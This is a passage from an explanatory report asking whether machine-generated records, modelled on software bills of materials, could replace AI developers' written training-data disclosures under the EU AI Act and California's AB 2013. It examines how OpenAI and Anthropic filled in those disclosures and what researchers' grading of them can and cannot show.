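# Software Bills of Materials as a Template for Machine-Generated Records of AI Training Data

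## What a software bill of materials is and what US rules require

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured, machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. A component is any part that people can identify and track separately, such as a library of ready-made code. Software companies assemble much of what they sell from open-source and commercial components, which often contain other components, so a buyer may know little about what a product contains. In a cybersecurity order, President Joe Biden compared an SBOM to the list of ingredients on food packaging (Federal Register, 2021).

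The SBOM is also a possible model for records of AI training data, which is the text, images, code and other material that an AI model learns from. Developers gather this data from sources such as websites, licensed collections and their own users, then clean and select it. At present, their staff mostly describe it in written disclosures. If a tool can list the contents of a program, perhaps the software that trains a model could record the data it used, and that record could replace the written disclosures.

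### A three-component example

Suppose a small company sells WeatherDesk, a program that shows the forecast. Its programmers wrote the screens and menus themselves but used a free library, FetchLib, to download the weather data. The volunteers behind FetchLib in turn relied on CryptoCore, a library that encrypts internet connections. (All three are fictional.) A simplified SBOM for WeatherDesk would look like this:

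| Component | Producer | Version | License | Depends on | Hash (start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherDesk | WeatherDesk Inc. | 4.0 | Proprietary | FetchLib | 7c1e90… |
| FetchLib | FetchLib project | 2.3 | MIT | CryptoCore | b04fa2… |
| CryptoCore | CryptoCore project | 1.1 | Apache-2.0 | None | e95d37… |

Suppose a researcher finds a security flaw in CryptoCore 1.1. CryptoCore is a transitive dependency of WeatherDesk, meaning a dependency of a dependency, and a hospital that runs WeatherDesk has probably never heard of it. If the hospital has stored SBOMs for its software, its staff can search them for CryptoCore 1.1 and follow the "depends on" column up to a product on their own machines. Otherwise, they have to ask the vendor, who may have to check.

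The search doesn't show whether the hospital is in danger, because the inventory only lists what the software contains. WeatherDesk may never run the faulty part of CryptoCore, or the compiler (the program that turns source code into a form computers can run) may have removed it. The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) therefore recommends that suppliers publish a separate notice on whether a given flaw affects their product.

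### The 17 data fields

The current US baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. CISA published it on July 29, 2026 with 17 partner agencies from the United States and abroad. "Minimum elements" are the data fields and practices that every SBOM should have. The Department of Commerce's 2021 version had seven fields, and the new one has 17.

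Eight of the fields describe components. Three give the component's name, producer and version so that a human reader can identify it. The producer is whoever created the component; the 2021 version used the term "supplier", which caused confusion when one party wrote the software and another distributed it. A fourth field holds at least one identifier that programs can look up in databases of known flaws. The dependency field links a component to another that it needs to work, and the license field points to the component's terms of use. The last two fields hold a hash and the name of the algorithm that produced it.

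A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character in the file changes the value, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The hospital could compute the hash of its copy of the CryptoCore file and compare it with the hash in the SBOM. If they match, the hospital has the file that the SBOM's author listed, rather than an altered file with the same name and version number. CISA asks authors to compute the hash from the executable file, and to mark the value as unknown if they have no access to that file.

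The remaining nine fields describe the SBOM itself:

- the author, which is the organization that ran the tool and not the tool, and the author's digital signature
- the date and time of the latest change, and the version of the SBOM
- the name and version of the data format
- the name and version of the tool, and the "generation context", which is the stage of the software's life at which the author made the list

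To make a digital signature, the author runs the document through a signing program with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

The generation context affects what an SBOM contains. A build is the process that turns source code and its dependencies into software that runs. An author can create an SBOM from the source code before the build, record it during the build, or reconstruct it afterward by analyzing the finished program, and the results may differ. The Department of Commerce gave the example of a compiler pulling in a slightly different version of a component than the source code led people to expect. It advised buyers to ask for an SBOM from the build, because that captures the software as the developer made it. This advice is the closest parallel in SBOM practice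 to logging a training run while it happens.

The two dominant SBOM formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX. Both are open international standards, with files that programs can process and people can read. In 2021 the Department of Commerce also listed SWID tags, but CISA has since dropped them because few people use them for SBOMs.

CISA also sets out practices for authors, who should issue a new SBOM with every new version of the software and state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. They should list every component, including transitive dependencies, whereas the 2021 baseline required only top-level components. CISA's reason is that if a newly discovered flaw affects a component that isn't in the SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that the product is safe from it. An SBOM with gaps doesn't support that conclusion. Similarly, a novelist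 who couldn't find a book in an incomplete list of training data could not conclude that the developer hadn't used it.

The 2026 text lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software because training data consists largely of such files. CISA includes AI software in the scope of the minimum elements but adds no fields for it. It leaves datasets to separate guidance that it issued with its G7 partners in May 2026.

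### From the 2021 order to the 2026 text

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Department of Commerce, began convening companies and experts on SBOMs in 2018, before there were any federal rules on them. President Biden gave the work legal backing on May 12, 2021 with Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021). The order gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to publish minimum elements for an SBOM. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, to issue guidance on secure software covering ten topics, one of them "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product".

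In the same order, Biden directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, to make agencies comply with the guidance. He also asked for new contract language requiring suppliers to comply and to attest that they had. Together, these steps looked like the start of a general SBOM mandate.

No general mandate followed. When the Department of Commerce published the first minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021, it put regulatory and procurement requirements out of scope and warned readers not to treat the document as a new federal requirement. That left OMB to decide what agencies should demand from vendors. In memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, OMB director Young (2022) told agencies to obtain a self-attestation before using a vendor's software, in which the vendor states that it follows NIST's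 secure development practices. An SBOM "may be required by the agency", depending on how critical the software was. Any SBOM an agency required had to be in a format from the Commerce list.

So the policy only required vendors to fill in a form about themselves, which is closer to a written disclosure of training data than to a log.

Biden tried to tighten the system four days before leaving office. In Executive Order 14144, which the Federal Register (2025) published on January 17, 2025, he called for contracts to require vendors to send CISA machine-readable attestations and "artifacts" to support them. CISA would check a sample of the attestations against the artifacts, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results and could refer failures to the Attorney General. This was the closest the government came to checking vendors' statements against records on a large scale. But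 Biden defined artifacts as computer records or data "generated manually or by automated means", so a record typed by an employee could have qualified.

President Donald Trump deleted the plan on June 6, 2025, in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*. For the moment, vendors still had to submit written attestations under the 2021 order, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*.

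On January 23, 2026, OMB's new director, Vought (2026), rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05). Vought called the earlier policy's software accounting processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the old attestation form, and they may write contracts that require a vendor to provide a current SBOM on request. Vought added that contracts of this kind for cloud services should specify an SBOM of the system as it actually runs.

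The rescission mainly ended the compulsory attestation. Vought left the decision about SBOMs to each agency, as Young had. Six months later CISA published the 2026 minimum elements, urged organizations to request SBOMs that meet them, and wrote that the elements "do not create new requirements".

### What is binding today

The clearest US requirement to provide an SBOM applies to makers of medical devices. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*), a company that wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve a "cyber device" must submit an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. A cyber device is one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The company does not have to publish the SBOM. The section became law on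 December 29, 2022, and took effect 90 days later. Congress did not specify a format, tool or signature, but it let the government ask for more information and add requirements by regulation.

FDA provides some of the detail in guidance, which does not bind manufacturers. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the September 2023 guidance included details on what to put in an SBOM. In the current version, from February 2026, FDA recommends that manufacturers include the SBOM in a security risk management report and make it possible to trace connections among the SBOM, the threat analysis and the testing records. The certification organization NSF found in *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance* that the core expectations had not changed from the previous version.

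A contract can require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials where no statute does, but this duty applies only to companies that want the contract. In *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025), for example, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies interested in work on Golden Dome, the US missile defense program, to prepare bills of materials with documentation for each component throughout the supply chain.

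The European Union has a much broader rule in its Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. CISA notes that manufacturers of "products with digital elements" must provide an SBOM as part of their technical documentation. This covers most software and connected hardware on the EU market, including products from American companies. The SBOM must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level dependencies. The regulation entered into force on December 10, 2024. Under the adopted text, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies from September 11, 2026, and most other obligations, including the SBOM requirement, apply from December 11, 2027.

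### Machine-readable, machine-generated, signed, accurate

US policy on SBOMs was less strict than many accounts suggest. The 2021 order pointed toward requiring SBOMs from federal vendors, but since 2022 OMB had let agencies decide whether to require them. The subsections on vendors that Trump deleted covered attestations and artifacts and did not mention SBOMs by name. Axios' *Trump quietly throws out Biden's cyber policies* (2025) nonetheless reported that a "broad requirement" for federal vendors to provide an SBOM was gone.

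The US government has no general requirement that machines generate these inventories. The Department of Commerce listed automatic generation under "automation support" in 2021, and CISA now tells organizations to use available tools and asks for the tool's name, so both plainly expected organizations to generate the inventories mostly with software. But CISA's firm request is for machine-processable data, and it describes the timestamp as the moment when the author last changed the data "either manually or using a software tool".

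The confusion comes from treating four properties as one, when an SBOM can have some without the others. An SBOM is machine-readable if other programs can process it, even if a WeatherDesk employee typed the three rows of the table into a CycloneDX file by hand. It is machine-generated if a tool worked out the contents by examining the software or its build, even if the tool printed its findings on paper. It is signed if the author has attached a digital signature. If the employee forgot CryptoCore and then signed the file, the hospital could verify the signature and still miss the flaw. An SBOM has been checked for accuracy only if somebody has compared the list with the software itself, for example by running a second tool on the finished program.

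CISA's guidance is firm about format, encourages the use of tools, and includes a field for the signature. But it puts the accuracy, coverage and completeness of SBOM data outside the scope of the minimum elements, and suggests that organizations use other tools to look for components the SBOM's author left out. TechInformed reported this gap in an article headlined *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

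CISA also withdrew an allowance for errors. In 2021 the Department of Commerce had asked recipients to tolerate occasional honest mistakes because the practice was new. CISA now writes that the technology has improved enough for recipients to "expect SBOM data to be accurate". It offers no measurements, and researchers who have tested SBOM tools are a more reliable source on this point.

US law on SBOMs is therefore a weaker precedent for training data records than the analogy suggests. A regulator who wanted developers to keep automatic records could cite the SBOM as a format that many organizations already use, and the medical device law as a case where Congress made an inventory compulsory. But the US government never adopted a general rule that replaced companies' own statements with machine-made records.

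### The argument about training data

The case for machine-made records of training data has to rest on its merits, then. A training pipeline is the sequence of programs that collects, cleans, selects and mixes data and feeds it to a model in training. A pipeline log is the record that those programs write automatically of what they read, changed, kept and used. The argument that such logs could replace written disclosures has five premises:

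1. Machine-made software inventories are accurate. Otherwise the SBOM is a poor example to copy.
2. A training run is enough like a build. A build combines a fairly definite set of components, whereas a pipeline may pass billions of documents through many rounds of cleaning and sampling, and its programs have to record what happened at each of them.
3. The log covers what disclosures are for. Readers of a disclosure may want to know whether the developer had the right to use a book, or why it removed one kind of website and kept another. A list of files and hashes need not contain either answer.
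4. The log can be trusted. The developer controls the machines that write it, and could switch logging off for one dataset or edit the file afterward.
5. The log can be shown to those who need it. A complete record may expose trade secrets or personal data, and a record that nobody outside the company can see does not disclose anything.

The argument depends on some of the five premises more than others. The accuracy of software inventories supports it by analogy. If SBOM tools turned out to be unreliable, a well-designed pipeline log might still be reliable, but its advocates would have to show that directly. The coverage premise matters more, because even a perfectly accurate log couldn't replace a written disclosure if it didn't cover permission or the reasons for filtering.

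Existing tools seem to help most with trust, though perhaps less than they appear to. The 2021 order, as published in the Federal Register, requires agencies to protect logs of activity on federal computer systems cryptographically and to verify them periodically against their hashes. A developer could treat a pipeline log the same way, which would let an outsider detect later changes, but the hashes would not reveal a dataset that the developer had kept out of the log from the start.

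## What developers write about their training data, and how far it can be checked

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require AI developers to write and publish their own disclosures about their training data. A pipeline log could replace these disclosures only if it served their purpose at least as well, which depends partly on what they contain and how much of it an outsider can check.

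### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company that puts one on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it, using a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and its instructions. The summary must cover every stage of training and every kind of data, copyrighted or not, and is due by the day the model goes on the market.

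The first part of the form identifies the company and the model and gives the amount of data in very broad bands. For text, the unit is the token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer ticks "less than 1 billion", "1 billion to 10 trillion" or "more than 10 trillion", so the top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. The cut-offs for images are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares the summaries of several developers and notes that the bands often group very different models together. The developers differed more in their answers about sources.

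Those questions make up the second part, which has six categories of source. One of them, private datasets, has separate rules for licensed and unlicensed data:

| Source of the data | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the others |
| Private datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it signed any licenses, and for which kinds of content (text, images and so on) |
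| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawler's name, purpose and behavior, the collection dates, the kinds of site and the top domain names |
| User data | Whether it used any, and which products the data came from |
| Synthetic data (made by AI models) | The names of the models that made it, if they are on the market, and some information about any others |
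| Anything else | A description in words |

The Commission asks for less detail where it sees more risk to trade secrets. It asks little about licensed data, for example, on the grounds that the rightsholders already know about the agreements they signed. It asks for the most detail about public datasets, since anyone can download them.

The threshold for naming even public datasets is high. A dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used, measured after filtering. A developer that used public text datasets totaling 10 trillion tokens would have to name any dataset above 300 billion tokens. A collection of a million books, at roughly 100,000 tokens each, comes to 100 billion, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it.

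For scraped websites, the developer must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If a crawler collected text from 10 million domains, the list would have a million names but would probably leave out a novelist's personal website. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

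Soon after the form appeared, Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers could not tell from the domain rule whether to rank domains separately for text, images and other content or all together, or how to measure size.

In the third part of the form, developers describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and, in general terms, how they removed illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. The European Commission doesn't ask developers to explain the choices about data they make to improve a model's abilities, or to give the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. A company can therefore complete the whole form without explaining why it dropped one kind of website and kept another.

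### How OpenAI and Anthropic filled in the form

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In the field for the top domain names, OpenAI listed only types of websites, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and "region-specific portals".

Some of OpenAI's answers are hard to interpret. The form has a yes-or-no question about whether the developer has signed licenses with rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it, explaining that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to content that isn't public. OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether it had trained the model on users' interactions with "the AI model", and "yes" for its other products, including ChatGPT. The "no" may well be correct, since a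 model has no public users before its release. But somebody who read only that answer would conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations with chatbots, although OpenAI writes in the next field that it may.

OpenAI added that its description of the types and quantities of data applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". So the summary partly describes training that hadn't happened yet, which could not be recorded in a log.

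Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows much the same pattern. It names Common Crawl and mentions "specialized datasets" on GitHub and Hugging Face without identifying them. For the top domain names, it lists kinds of site and says the data includes addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. When asked which AI models on the market had generated its synthetic data, Anthropic gave types of model, such as "speech to text models", whereas OpenAI had named three of its own GPT models. Anthropic marked audio as "not applicable", but the mention of speech-to-text models suggests that some of the text began as recordings.

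In the catch-all category, Anthropic disclosed that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts", but it didn't say how many or which ones.

Other developers also left out the domain names. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported in August that no developer had said which specific websites it crawled. The Commission's wording may have encouraged this. Its form asks for "a list" and suggests a downloadable file, but its notice describes the same item as a summary of the list "in a summarised narrative form". A company could cite the notice to justify a sentence about kinds of website, but it would have trouble explaining how that sentence covers the top 10% of domains.

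The gap matters to anyone trying to use the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab gave the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped. Most developers also failed to say which version of Common Crawl they had used. Common Crawl periodically publishes new versions containing different pages, so a website owner who doesn't know which version a developer used can't look up whether it included their pages.

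### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 is shorter and does not include a form. AGORA's text of the law, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires developers that make a generative AI system available to Californians to post documentation of the system's training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022. The first documents were due on January 1, 2026, and developers must post documentation again before each new release or substantial modification. Systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are those made for national security or defense and available only to federal bodies.

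The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is short enough to fit nearly whole beside them:

| What the law asks about | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data |
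| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, image, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Third-party partners provide access to some of it |
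| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers) | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, and the purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and still continuing |
| When it first used the data | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

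The statement doesn't name a model. The same five short paragraphs cover everything OpenAI offers to the public in California.

Anthropic's document is longer and takes the topics one by one. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compared the two and found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Anthropic gave more context. It wrote that it collects public web pages with its own crawler, for instance, whereas OpenAI didn't explain how it gets public data. Anthropic also described personal information as "incidentally" present in data from the internet. Goodwin's lawyers thought both companies had written their answers to satisfy the law while giving away nothing about individual datasets. The legislature made that easier by never defining how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. (Another developer, xAI, is suing to have the law struck down.)

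Johnston was much harsher in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, arguing that the document falls short even of the law's minimum. Anthropic gave no date of first use for any dataset. For the collection period, it referred readers to the technical document published with each model, but Johnston checked the one for Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't find the period there. Anthropic wrote that the datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset. Johnston still thought the document might be the best of those from the large developers.

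Johnston also believes that Claude wrote the document. An AI-text detector called Pangram classified it as entirely machine-written, and the file's title still began with "[DRAFT]". Johnston put the chance that AI had generated it at about 99.99%, based on the detector's claimed error rate on human writing (1 in 10,000), but the chance of error in this case also depends on how common AI-written disclosures are. Stronger evidence comes from a test that anyone can repeat, in which Johnston gave Claude the statute's text, asked for a vague policy for an imaginary AI company, and got back documents with phrases nearly identical to some of Anthropic's.

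If Johnston is right, the disclosure was machine-generated in that a chatbot wrote it, not in that software logged the data as it was used. A chatbot can write a plausible disclosure from the text of the law without any information about the data.

### One company, two disclosures

A company that publishes under both laws gives outsiders something to compare, and the documents don't always fit together.

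Anthropic described its datasets in California as "comprising billions of tokens", but in the EU it ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for Claude Opus 5. The two descriptions are unlikely to both be accurate, even though the California document is older than Claude Opus 5, given how much data other companies were already using. Johnston noted that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and estimated that "billions" was too low by a factor of between ten thousand and a million.

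OpenAI's dates don't match either. It told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018, but in the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra it dated its own crawling from "approximately March 2013" to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013. The date may refer to the age of the web pages or to an archive that somebody else had collected, but the form has a separate category for public archives, and OpenAI didn't explain.

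The third mismatch concerns books. In 2024, according to Johnston, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, a process that destroys the printed copies. Johnston found no sign of this in the California document, which mentioned web scraping and commercial arrangements with third parties. Anthropic's EU summary does mention physical texts, in one sentence. The most likely reason for the difference is the EU form. In its last category, developers state whether they used data from any other source, and the instructions give media that the developer digitized itself as an example. A company that has scanned a large number of books can't easily answer "no". The California law only requires "the sources or owners of the datasets", which makes it easier to leave something out.

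Comparisons like these can show that something is wrong or unclear, but somebody would need the company's own records to tell which document is right.

### How researchers graded the summaries

The most thorough assessment of the EU summaries is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the same group in Dublin. It divides the form into 242 questions, including 46 on scraped data and 17 on data processing. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0) and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. The provider's name has a weight of 5, and the list of large public datasets has a weight of 20. A second evaluator then reviews the scores.

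The scores produce two grades, each from A+ to F. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. "Usefulness" combines accessibility with how easily the intended readers can understand the document.

By January 2026, five months after the obligation began, the researchers had found only five summaries to grade. They had looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. One of the five was a Microsoft file about its Phi-4 model that was not labeled a public summary. In response to the form's question about public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any summaries.

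The AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2, 2026, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had suggested that the large developers were delaying until then. The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked "v1" and dated July 30, three days before the deadline. By August 7, the researchers had found 39 summaries.

By early December the number had reached 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page where the group keeps its results. It had graded 64 of them. For transparency, 15 summaries got an A or B of some kind, 46 got a C or C+, and three did worse. The grades for usefulness were lower, with 11 in the A and B range, 26 in the C range and 27 at D+ or below. A selection shows the pattern:

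| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
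| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Small developers that emphasize open data did best, while the companies with the most widely used models mostly scored in the C and D range. This shows that a developer can fill in the form well without a large legal department. But the comparison is a little unfair to the large companies, because the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face reported no scraping of their own and no user data, so they mainly had to name and link to public datasets. A company that also has its own crawler, private deals and a chatbot with many millions of users has far more to describe, and more that it would prefer to keep from competitors.

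The researchers also counted the form's optional fields as compulsory, to reward companies that volunteered more, so a C doesn't mean that a company broke the law. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only one possibility and that they haven't yet tested it with the summaries' intended users.

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary and don't have one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI, but it calls this analysis preliminary. Some of the 46 may not need their own summary, because a company can use one for several models if the contents are identical. For instance, the lab lists GPT-5.6 Sol as missing a summary, but OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna. The lab wrote that OpenAI might not have to publish another if it built Sol on Luna without significant changes.

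### What the AI Office has asked

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office has had formal powers since August 2, 2026 to investigate developers of general-purpose models and enforce the rules. It can demand corrections to a summary, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps in the summaries for those models where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they disclose and explain the gaps.

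The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Copyright is the closest of the three to training data, and Euractiv described an avalanche of requests about it. The AI Accountability Lab, citing other Euractiv reporting, says the AI Office is also investigating whether developers have complied with the rule on summaries. But it is unclear from Virkkunen's description whether the AI Office asked any company for evidence of what was in its training data.

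The Commission also says that the AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but will not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" or check whether a developer used specific content. It points someone such as a novelist who suspects that a summary conceals the use of her books to mediation and the courts.

### What the grades do not test

Blankvoort and colleagues grade the summaries on six qualities, including "correctness", which they define as information that is "accurate, validated, and reliable". They describe reading and scoring the documents but mention no comparison with the training data itself, so a high grade for correctness may not mean that a summary is true.

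An outsider can check the answers to some of their questions, such as whether a link works or a date is in the right format. Only the developer knows the answers to others, such as "Are no large publicly available datasets which were used left out?" or whether the stated number of tokens is accurate.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary of the model's training data about 40% for completeness and 84% for correctness. Five of the eight sections, including those on user data and private datasets, scored 100% for correctness. For the private datasets, that score can mean at most that the evaluators found no error, because Anthropic doesn't name the datasets and the evaluators couldn't have confirmed what it wrote about them.

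The scoring could reward a false answer. If a developer states that it used no synthetic data, the evaluators skip the follow-up questions, which is reasonable if the statement is true. But a developer that lied about using synthetic data would get full marks for that section, while an honest one that said "yes" and gave few details would lose points. Similarly, the image-model developer Bria AI did well partly because it stated that it trains only on licensed data, and the form has few questions about licensed data. Bria's statement may be true, but its grade is not evidence for or against it.

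The researchers set out to measure whether the summaries are clear and detailed enough to use, so none of this is a criticism of them. A low grade is still informative, because a reader can see that the domain names are missing. A high grade means that the developer made specific statements, which someone with access to the right records could test.

Outsiders can check a few things without the company's help. A website owner can search the server's logs for visits from GPTBot or ClaudeBot, the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic name in their summaries, and see whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells them what not to collect. The logs show which pages a crawler took, but the company may have filtered those pages out before training. With an openly documented model such as Apertus, a researcher can download the public datasets and compare them with the description, but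 this can't prove that the developer used nothing else.

### What the lawsuits over books revealed

Court records are a rare way to check what companies write about their training data, because in a lawsuit the other side can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a group of authors sued over the use of their books, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Johnston recounts that the litigation exposed Anthropic's use of pirated books from the Books3 dataset and from two online collections, LibGen and PiLiMi.

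Readers of Anthropic's public descriptions would not have guessed that it had obtained pirated books. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes what the company wrote about its web crawler when it released Claude 4 in 2025, shortly before the court's main ruling. Anthropic wrote that the crawler followed robots.txt, stayed away from pages that require a password, and was easy for website owners to identify. It added that "we conduct diligence on the training data that we use". The statements about the crawler may all be true, but they don't apply to the pirated books, which Anthropic got by other means.

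Anthropic's California disclosure, which came after the settlement, doesn't mention the pirated books either. It says that the training data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". Johnston argues that the disclosure should have listed the pirated collections, because AB 2013 covers models released since 2022. That depends on whether Anthropic trained on those collections, which the disclosure doesn't settle. The law covers data used to train a system, and a company can download a book without training on it.

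Kadrey v. Meta, a similar lawsuit over Meta's Llama models, is a clearer example of a description that became vaguer over time. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among the training datasets, and the writers who sued relied on that paper. A year later, Meta wrote only that the data for Llama 3 came from publicly available sources. The lawsuit revealed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen and other pirate libraries. Anyone with an internet connection can do the same, so "publicly available" was literally accurate, but most readers would not have taken it to include pirated books.

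In both cases, the quoted descriptions were vague or were specific about a different source, and none contained a plain lie about books. A log that lists files from LibGen would disprove a company's statement that it used no pirated books, but nothing in a log could disprove a statement that the data "may include" copyrighted material or came from public sources. Of all the statements that OpenAI and Anthropic made under the two laws, "billions of tokens" is the most likely to be false, and it is one of the few that contain a number.

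Lawsuits can't serve as a routine check. They reveal only the data that somebody has sued over, often years after training. Before they could sue, the authors in both cases also needed some reason to suspect that a company had used their books, and a summary that names no books, datasets or websites doesn't give them one.

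## How accurate machine-generated software inventories are

People who want pipeline logs to replace written disclosures can cite the SBOM as a machine-generated record that already works. In 2026, several research teams tested SBOM tools on thousands of programs. The tools were nearly perfect on some kinds of software and very poor on others, depending largely on the information they started with.

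### Precision and recall

An inventory can list items that aren't in the software or omit items that are. Precision is the share of listed items that are actually in the software, and recall is the share of items in the software that are listed.

Suppose WeatherDesk, the fictional forecast program, has grown to ten components. A tool lists eight components, but only six of them are in the program. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A tool can do well on one measure by sacrificing the other. If it listed a single correct component, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. If it listed every library ever published, its recall would be 100% and its precision close to zero.

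With low precision, staff at the hospital that runs WeatherDesk would waste some time chasing flaws in software they don't have. Low recall is more dangerous, because they would never hear about some of the flaws in the software they use.

To calculate either number, researchers need an accurate list of what the program contains. Making one takes a lot of work, so researchers also check whether different tools agree. Two tools that agree may both be wrong, but if they produce different lists for the same program, at least one list is incomplete or incorrect, or the tools use different definitions of "component".

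### How often the tools agree

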